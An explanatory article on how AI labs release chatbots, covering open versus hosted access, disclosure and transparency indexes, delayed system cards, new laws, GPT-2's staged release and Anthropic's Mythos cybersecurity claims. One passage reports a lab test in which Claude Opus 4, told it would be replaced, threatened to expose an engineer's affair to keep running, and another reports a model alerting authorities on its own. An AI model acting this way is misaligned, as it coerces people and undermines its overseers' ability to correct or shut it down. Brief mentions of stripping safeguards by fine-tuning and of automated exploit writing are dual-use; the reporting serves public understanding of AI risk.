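# Critiques of how AI labs release their chatbots: secrecy, openness and restraint

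## What does a lab decide when it releases a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. The companies that build them are called AI labs, and the most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

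A lab releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. Critics say that labs tell the public too little about their models or give too much away, and that they restrict users too tightly or release systems before the systems are safe. These objections seem to contradict one another, but often all of them concern the same release.

The contradiction arises partly because the word "release" covers several separate decisions. A lab decides who may use the model, whether to publish its weights, what to disclose about it, which requests to block, when to take each step, and whether its own staff will use the model first.

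### The parts of a release

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model's output improves. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it. The easiest way to alter it is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. A model is open-weight if anyone may download that file, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, considers "open-weight" more accurate for most of them because their developers don't release the training code and data.

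The alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights. People use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Restricted access, which labs often call trusted access, is a narrower form in which the developer admits only people or organisations that it or a government has approved.

The weights are one of several things a lab can release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides these into access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them build a copy. Test results and documentation of the training data help with risk analysis, while training code and configuration settings help with copying. The original training data helps with both, which is one reason labs and their critics argue over it. A lab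 can release any of these without the others. Developers most often publish the risk information in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards and usually comes out at launch.

A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests or answers, or banning an account. Somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and that decision is rarely just technical. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose filter mainly blocked sexually explicit pictures and let violence and gore through.

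### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. She arranged the systems announced between 2018 and 2022 along a gradient of six levels. The levels differ in how much the developer can still do after the release and how much outsiders can do.

When a model is fully closed, nobody outside the developer can use it, and the public may not know it exists. The developer can change or delete the model and monitor every use of it. Outsiders can inspect only what the developer shows them, which may be a few flattering examples.

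Solaiman's next level is staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, by model size, number of users or set of features, with time to look for problems between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. The developer can stop before any later step, but it cannot take back weights it has already published, which outsiders can inspect and alter. The method also depends on keeping unreleased weights secure. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

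Staged release fits awkwardly on the gradient because it describes when access is given, whereas the other five levels describe how much. The newer list of seven access levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it out. The term has also broadened. As the forum post *Staged release* points out, once labs began to keep their weights private, it came to include releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or switching some features off at first. A lab can even move through most of the gradient in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, describes such a sequence for the model GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came out last.

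Solaiman treats hosted access through a simple interface and access through an API as separate levels. Either way, the developer can log requests, limit how many a user sends, block accounts, fix the one copy that everybody uses, or withdraw the model altogether. Outsiders can send inputs and study the outputs, and an API lets them do this systematically. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open research collective, used OpenAI's API to work out the undisclosed sizes of its GPT-3 models. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which weakens the developer's control because it can override safeguards even when the weights stay private. Hosted users cannot inspect the model's internals or keep a copy. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a hosted model may change without notice, so a researcher who repeats last month's test may be testing a different model.

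A developer loses most of these powers when it releases a downloadable model. It cannot monitor copies running on other people's machines. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can also ask hosting sites to take the file down, which deters casual users but does little to stop anyone who has already saved a copy. Outsiders can examine the model's inner workings, adapt it to a neglected language, run it on confidential records without sending them to another company, or strip out its safeguards. They still cannot reproduce it from scratch without the training data and code.

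People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and her co-authors calculated in 2025 that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware, even in a compressed form, required at least eight specialised chips, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not counting the servers. A university department may find such a model harder to use than a closed one that it can pay to use per request.

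Fully open release adds the data, the code and the documentation, so outsiders with enough computing power can inspect, alter and reproduce the whole system. The developer can then restrict use only through a licence, which it has little means of enforcing. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open, as fully open, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one level below that because its licence forbids certain uses.

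A lab also decides whether to gate access, that is, to select who can use the model. This choice is separate from where the release falls on the gradient, since a lab can gate either a hosted model or a download. Gating works much better for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke an account, whereas any approved user can pass on a downloaded file.

Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A lab can therefore correct the mistake of withholding a model's weights, although people will have lost time without them, but not the mistake of publishing them. Labs still largely decide for themselves how to weigh these two errors. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI across the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced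 models openly.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) defended hosted access as more than a compromise between releasing a model and withholding it. He argued that a file of weights is both information, which people can read and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the file gives people both, while a hosted service can let them use the tool, within limits the lab sets, without giving them the information.

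Shevlane uses "structured access" to mean an arrangement with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as trained refusals, and others are procedural, such as vetting users. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy that lacks them. Both sets are needed because a refusal offers no protection if users can easily train it away. In the terms of the gradient, the developer keeps the power to monitor use, patch the model and revoke access, while outsiders may inspect and alter the model only indirectly. For example, Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer an analysis program, which the developer would run on the private weights before returning the results.

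Shevlane argues against partial publication because no amount of information is enough for good uses but too little for bad ones. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that turns its calculations into text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot couldn't produce text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. For the same reason, Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI held back the larger sizes for a while but placed no controls on the sizes it published.

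Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API in 2020. OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it banned and those it judged case by case, and it could revise the list at any time. It then discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on the model, but later released a chatbot of its own, ChatGPT. Shevlane values the flexibility of hosted access, but that flexibility also gives the developer discretion over what to allow. He concedes that this concentrates power in the developer unless governments or independent bodies help to set the rules.

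### Use inside the company

Solaiman's levels don't describe how a developer uses its own model. A fully closed model may be unused or writing the code for its successor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that companies often use the most advanced systems internally first.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that also have outside customers, and they count any model that does sensitive work inside the lab, such as research, testing or producing training data. The wider definition is more useful because a company can use the same model differently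 from its customers. Kwon and Casper describe how staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. A customer's chatbot has none of these permissions. Customers also complain about public products, and journalists and rival firms test them, but outsiders get no such information about internal use unless the company chooses to report it.

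### Four complaints, six decisions

Each common complaint concerns one or more of these decisions. "Too secret" means that the lab discloses too little about what the model is or how the lab built and tested it. "Too open" means that the lab puts a dangerous capability within too many people's reach, above all by publishing weights. "Too restrictive" means that the lab shuts out people with a legitimate purpose, or that the model over-refuses, declining harmless requests or watering down its answers to them. "Too hasty" means that the lab deploys a model, inside or outside the company, before it has found and dealt with the dangers.

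Most of the decisions can draw a complaint whichever way the lab goes.

| Decision | Complaint if the lab goes further | Complaint if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Too open | Too restrictive |
| Whether to publish the weights | Too open | Too secret, from those who want to inspect them; too restrictive, from those who want to adapt them |
| What to disclose | Too open, if the details help someone copy the model or evade its safeguards | Too secret |
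| Which requests to block | Too restrictive | Too open |
| How soon to release | Too hasty | Too restrictive |
| Whether to use the model internally first | Too hasty, and too secret if nobody outside knows | Seldom any |

A single scale from closed to open cannot describe everything a lab decides when it releases a chatbot. One lab may let anyone use its chatbot for free but disclose nothing about the data behind it. Another may keep a model entirely from the public but carelessly grant it permissions on the company's own servers. Calling the second lab "cautious" because its model is closed would overlook the danger those permissions create.

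Some of the critics' demands therefore only appear to conflict. A lab can publish a fuller system card while keeping the weights private, but it cannot publish the weights for inspection and also keep them from criminals. Letting outsiders inspect the model without releasing the weights gives critics who want them published only part of what the weights themselves would.

### One chatbot, four releases

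Suppose a company finishes training a chatbot that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. This skill is dual use, because someone who learns of a flaw can repair it or use it to break in.

The company could publish the weights with full documentation. A hospital's security team could then check its own systems without showing its code to anyone, and academics could study how the model works. But a criminal could fine-tune away the model's refusals and search the same hospital's software for a way in, which leads to the complaint that the release is too open. How strong that complaint is depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If the company later changes its mind, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

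The company could instead host the model for the public behind strict filters. A student who asks why her own program crashes then gets a refusal because her question resembles an attacker's, and critics complain that the chatbot is too restrictive. The company can fix this problem quickly by loosening the filters, though it will have to guess how many of the people asking such questions are students.

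A third option is for the company to give access only to thirty approved firms and state in a two-page system card that the model is too dangerous for anyone else. The company can monitor all thirty and cut any of them off. Programmers outside the group will call the arrangement restrictive, but the complaint that it is too secret is harder to answer, because outsiders can't check whether the model is as dangerous as the company claims or whether the tests behind the claim were any good.

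Finally, the company could let its own engineers use the model to edit the company's code, then open a hosted version to everyone in the week that training ends, with the safety tests half done. Critics would call both uses too hasty. The company can switch off the public version within the hour and spend a month reviewing the edits, but attackers will still know about any flaws they used the model to find in other people's software before the shutdown.

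## What do labs keep secret about the models they sell?

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with almost 100 pages of documentation, most of it about what the model could do and what might go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has one short paragraph on how the company built it. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data before adjusting it with human feedback. The report omits the model's size, further details of its architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of disclosure.

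OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to share papers and code, and it described GPT-3 in a long research paper. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces how OpenAI's documentation became more scattered after GPT-4. The company described GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

### What outsiders could not check

Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* collected researchers' objections in the week of the launch. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic argued that without the dataset nobody could tell which biases the model had learned or where people shouldn't use it. He also suspected that OpenAI was hiding its data to make itself harder to sue, a motive the company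 hadn't mentioned. Artists had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, whose open training dataset let people look up their own pictures.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many rivals wanted to build the same thing. He added that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly early on. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, answered that anyone with the resources could do what OpenAI had done, and that the company was simply protecting its place in the market.

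The most concrete dispute was about test scores. OpenAI had advertised that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. An exam score is a poor measure of ability if the model saw the questions and answers during training, a problem researchers call contamination. To check for this, OpenAI took three random 50-character snippets from each question, searched the training data for them, and removed any question with a match. For exams, it reported the lower of the scores with and without those questions. It also found that parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it dropped that result.

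AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, called OpenAI's check for test questions in GPT-4's training data superficial, since a question with the names and numbers changed would pass it. They had some evidence that GPT-4 memorised answers. Its training data ended in September 2021, and it could regularly solve easy problems on the programming site Codeforces from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. This didn't affect OpenAI's published Codeforces score, because the company had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did badly. The bar exam result was probably unaffected too, as OpenAI seems to have had a new exam prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't repeat the experiment for most of the other exams because they couldn't reliably sort the questions by date.

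Later researchers looked for ways to test models without seeing their training data. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (2023) describes a test that hides one of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill the gap. A wrong answer could be almost anything, so a model that reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the question before. On MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 did so 57% of the time. This suggests it had seen some of the questions, but the figure is hard to interpret because some wrong answers are easy to guess from the others. With access to the training data, researchers could have searched it for the questions.

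The problem continued after GPT-4. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the flagship models of 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that no company adequately disclosed how much its model's training data overlapped with the data used to test it.

### Four kinds of secrecy

GPT-4 is the standard example of a lab hiding how it made a model. Labs have since stopped sharing some details they used to disclose. In 2024, OpenAI told the index's researchers that it had trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but in 2025 it wouldn't name a provider for its o3 model. News organisations have reported many deals in which AI companies pay for training data, but of the 13 companies, only IBM listed its licensed sources.

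A lab can also withhold its test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, whereas an account of its risks might be used against the company in court.

In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) describe a six-page model card, Google's name for a system card, that lacked key results such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Google also wouldn't say at first whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had examined the model. It confirmed that the institute had in August 2025, five months after launch. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI products, Google mentioned outside testers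 for the Gemini app but didn't name them.

The same model became the best-known example of a late system card. Google released it in late March 2025 as a "preview" and said on April 2 that documentation was "forthcoming". The six-page card appeared in mid-April, and a longer report followed in late June. Google had made several promises to publish such documentation. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list a White House pledge of July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newsletter Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* added that the launch announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

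Google denied the charge that it had broken its commitments, and said it would publish a fuller report once the final version was generally available. Whether that answers the charge depends on whether the preview counts as a release. Google was already offering it widely to American college students, who faced the model's risks whether or not Google considered it finished. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the report might be delayed either because Google hadn't finished its safety tests or because it had finished them and was now holding back the results until full release. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and only the first would mean that Google had released an inadequately tested model.

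In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it did not consider it "a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many tests. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so it could have been riskier than GPT-4o without being a frontier model. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks below the level at which it would refuse to release a model, and Kahn and Nolan note that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a system card and published one in August.

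Labs also hide some of the text their models write. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. When OpenAI launched its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this reasoning, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed its R1 model's reasoning in full. The full text can reveal a wrong assumption or an invented source that a summary leaves out, though it may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. The transparency index now gives companies a point for showing users the full reasoning.

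### How the transparency index works

Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 disclosures. In the 2025 edition, 34 of these concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, compute and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 concern its use, from the number of users to how the company enforces its rules. To earn the point on web crawling, for example, a company must name its crawler and explain how website owners can opt out.

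Each participating company chooses one flagship model in consultation with the researchers and reports on all 100 items. If a company declines to report, the researchers search its public documents. Two researchers score every item independently, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. The company can then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average that year.

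Companies earn points only for disclosing information. A company that published alarming test results would score the same as one that published reassuring ones, and disclosing the cost of training counts as much as disclosing the results of a risk test.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Who compiled the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) | The researchers |
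| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, a project of Hugging Face and ServiceNow) | 33 (Adept) | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, who helped found the index, said he hoped a public ranking would motivate companies to disclose more. For a while it seems to have worked. In their 2024 reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 items each. Part of that year's rise in scores therefore came from the researchers asking companies for information, because in 2023 they had scored only what they could find.

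The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several of the others stricter. For instance, a company could no longer earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation". Four companies entered the ranking for the first time, including the two at the bottom. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This lowers the average, because reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Researchers searching public documents can't find facts that a company has never published, but companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive to begin with.

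For these reasons, the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much disclosure declined. Comparing the same item at the same company gives better evidence. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Meta stopped stating how many chips it had used and gave only the type of chip and the total hours. These cases show that some companies became more secretive, but they are too few to show how much more secretive the industry as a whole became.

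The index also shows that whether a company publishes its model's weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their flagship models as open-weight and scored 32, 31 and 26. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their weights private and scored 46 and 35, although neither earned more than three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into the model.

### Do trade secrets and security justify the silence?

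The trade-secret defence is strongest for a model's architecture, size, compute and the methods for selecting and cleaning its data. These are expensive to work out, and a competitor who knew them could skip many failed experiments. Google told the index's researchers that its compute figures, combined with the model's size, architecture and a summary of its data, could reveal its approach to competitors. Even a figure for energy use may help a rival who knows the hardware to estimate the compute. A lab could avoid this by reporting one annual energy total for all its training.

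IBM and the business software company Writer publish how much compute and money they spent on their models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. These cases prove that a company can publish such figures and stay in business, but not that a frontier lab could do so without losing anything. Granite 3 8B is a small model, and IBM sells to businesses that may insist on knowing what they are buying.

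The defence doesn't cover most safety information. A rival learns nothing about how to build a model from the share of test questions that appeared in its training data, the name of an outside tester, or whether a lab removes users' data from its training sets when they ask. Wan and colleagues found that Google, Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI, among others, leave this last point unclear. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 items, that the information was proprietary. Readers can't tell from that answer which information a competitor could use and which the company would just prefer not to discuss.

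A lab has good security reasons to withhold the exact prompts that drew weapons instructions out of a model, any method of getting past its safeguards that still works, and details of how its filters work. Google also argues that detailed lists of data sources would help attackers plant harmful text where its crawlers will collect it. That is a reason to leave some websites off the list, but hardly a reason to withhold the size of the dataset or the languages in it.

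Labs can also describe their security measures without undermining them. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, at a level of detail that Wan and colleagues think weakens that protection little or not at all. A lab can likewise say whether it finished its safety tests, and roughly what the results were, without telling anyone how to misuse the model.

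Secrecy about a model's size and compute is harder to judge. OpenAI's appeal to safety in 2023 makes sense if such details help other groups build dangerous models sooner. But withholding them also protects OpenAI's market position, so the decision alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. Under the Seoul commitments, companies could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they were to share those details with their home government. The government, or an independent auditor, could use them to test a lab's claims only if it had the expertise to assess them.

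Neither defence covers the fear of lawsuits, which Schmidt suspected in 2023 was a motive for secrecy. That motive is plausible, given that Anthropic has since paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. But a lab's fear of being sued gives the public no reason to accept its secrecy, since the people whose work it may have used are among those with the best claim to know whether it did.

### When candour makes the headlines

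Labs also complain that full disclosure can bring them worse publicity than saying little. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. The card described a test in which staff placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The model learned from them that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer left it running. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone.

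According to *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), headlines then announced that the model "resorted to blackmail", often with little indication that the company and the engineer were fictional. Anthropic also faced an online backlash over another test, in which the model reported unethical behaviour to the authorities. Some critics said the results made them distrust the company. Goldman worried that other labs would conclude it was safer to disclose less.

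The worry is reasonable, but the timing doesn't support it as an explanation for the gaps of 2025. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 took place in April, a month before the blackmail story. Anthropic still ranked fourth of 13 in that year's index, behind three companies that sell mainly to businesses. The episode is a stronger argument for explaining tests well than for withholding them. Readers need to know that a scenario was artificial, how often the behaviour occurred and what the lab changed as a result. In this case, Anthropic launched the model with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model.

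This kind of publicity puts honest labs at a disadvantage as long as disclosure is voluntary. If every lab had to publish comparable results, a frank system card would stand out less.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of those risks, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

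The law defines a frontier model by its compute, so a lab can't exempt a model by pointing out that it has a better one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A public preview like Gemini's would probably also count as a release, because the law covers making a model available to third parties for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a model's size, its compute or its reasoning text. Developers may black out passages in the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They send their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company to a state agency, and the public doesn't see them.

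New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols, again with redactions, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following an official template. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the EU's code of practice, expect this to improve disclosure about training data, the area where companies have been most secretive. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Of the 13 companies in the index, seven had signed all of it by late 2025, xAI had signed part, and Meta and four others had signed none.

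Signatories must document a model's design, size and compute, but this information is for regulators and, in part, for companies that build on the model. The code only encourages signatories to consider making it public. For the most capable models, they also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, though they may leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI could therefore still publish a report today that omitted GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, but it would have to publish a summary of the training data. The Act's penalties for noncompliance began to apply in August 2026.

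## Is "too dangerous to release" a safety judgement or a sales pitch?

When a lab says a model is too dangerous to release, outsiders can't easily check the claim without access to the model. OpenAI made such a claim about the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic made one about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both times, some critics replied that the company was advertising.

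Calling "too dangerous to release" a sales pitch can mean that the lab exaggerates what its model can do, exaggerates the harm people would do with it, or profits from the announcement. Critics often treat these as one claim, although each needs different evidence. A company can profit from a true warning. A model may also do everything its developer says and still add little danger, because criminals already have equally good tools or because defenders can respond in time.

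### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest model and a technical paper, but kept back the larger models and the full training dataset. The company feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

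OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that the press then ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while the researchers who could have judged the model had no access. OpenAI's published case for the danger was a bullet-point list of general risks. EFF wanted academics to have the full model, partly so they could study those risks and look for ways to reduce them.

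EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. OpenAI had no equivalent of a software maker to warn, and it had set no date for publication. EFF thought waiting might even increase the danger, because powerful institutions would rebuild the model while everyone else remained ignorant of what it could do.

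In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning, reported that many academics in the field said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to generate hype. Howard agreed that the model contained no great technical advance. But he thought that showing something to be possible is often the hardest step in developing a technology, and he said every non-specialist he had spoken to was amazed by the results.

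He then estimated the cost of copying the model. Renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Withholding the model would therefore give the public at least a couple of months to prepare, which he thought worthwhile. It would also shut out small organisations, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government that wanted to sway an election, and he feared such governments most. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

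Howard was right that others could copy GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated it and planned to publish his version, but decided not to after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million one in August and the largest in November. By then it accepted that secrecy wouldn't stop motivated people from reproducing its results.

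GPT-2 could write believable text. Researchers at Cornell University had the models continue a *New York Times* article and asked people to judge the results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those of the two larger models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. But the researchers had picked the three or four most readable stories from each batch of 20. When they repeated the study without picking stories by hand, the largest model was only slightly better than the next one down, so OpenAI held back a fairly small improvement by waiting the last three months.

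There is less evidence about the danger. OpenAI watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people discussing misuse but nobody clearly carrying it out. Those who discussed it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, which suggests that the warning drew some would-be abusers to the model.

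OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far". This gives limited support to the people who thought the company had exaggerated the danger. Forum monitoring rarely catches governments or sophisticated criminals, the attackers Howard worried about, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The company also wrote the report as it released the largest model, so its nine months of monitoring mostly covered a period when the public had only the smaller ones. The results couldn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

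### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

Anthropic's warning in 2026 was much more specific. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it didn't plan to make generally available. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before others had similar tools.

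A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or technique that uses it. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's staff tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report if it found something. Staff ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out trivial reports.

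The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was in turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test used a stand-in for Firefox without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains an attack, so a real browser would have been harder to break into.

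Anthropic published details of a few flaws that maintainers had already patched, which outside experts could check. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, let anyone on the internet take full control of a server that used a common file-sharing service. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote the exploit without human help after the first request. They also reported that, after several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but couldn't turn any of them into a remote attack.

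More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic instead published a hash, a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it matches. The hashes proved that Anthropic held certain files in April and couldn't replace them later without detection, but not that the files described real flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that, for all a reader could tell, the files might be empty. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

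In 2019, OpenAI gave no specific examples of harm and no timetable. Anthropic's claims were easier to test, and people soon began testing them.

### How far the sceptics' numbers hold up

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected that Anthropic had spent about $20,000 to find one flaw in OpenBSD. The figure is accurate, but it covered about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen less serious findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If $20,000 is the price of a thorough search, it would deter an amateur but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Howard had said much the same about the cost of copying GPT-2.

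Critics also pointed out that people had checked very few of the findings. In April, professional contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic projected from this that it had found over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But it had sent the contractors the most severe bugs first, so the sample may not have represented the rest. A random sample of that size would have been large enough for a rough estimate.

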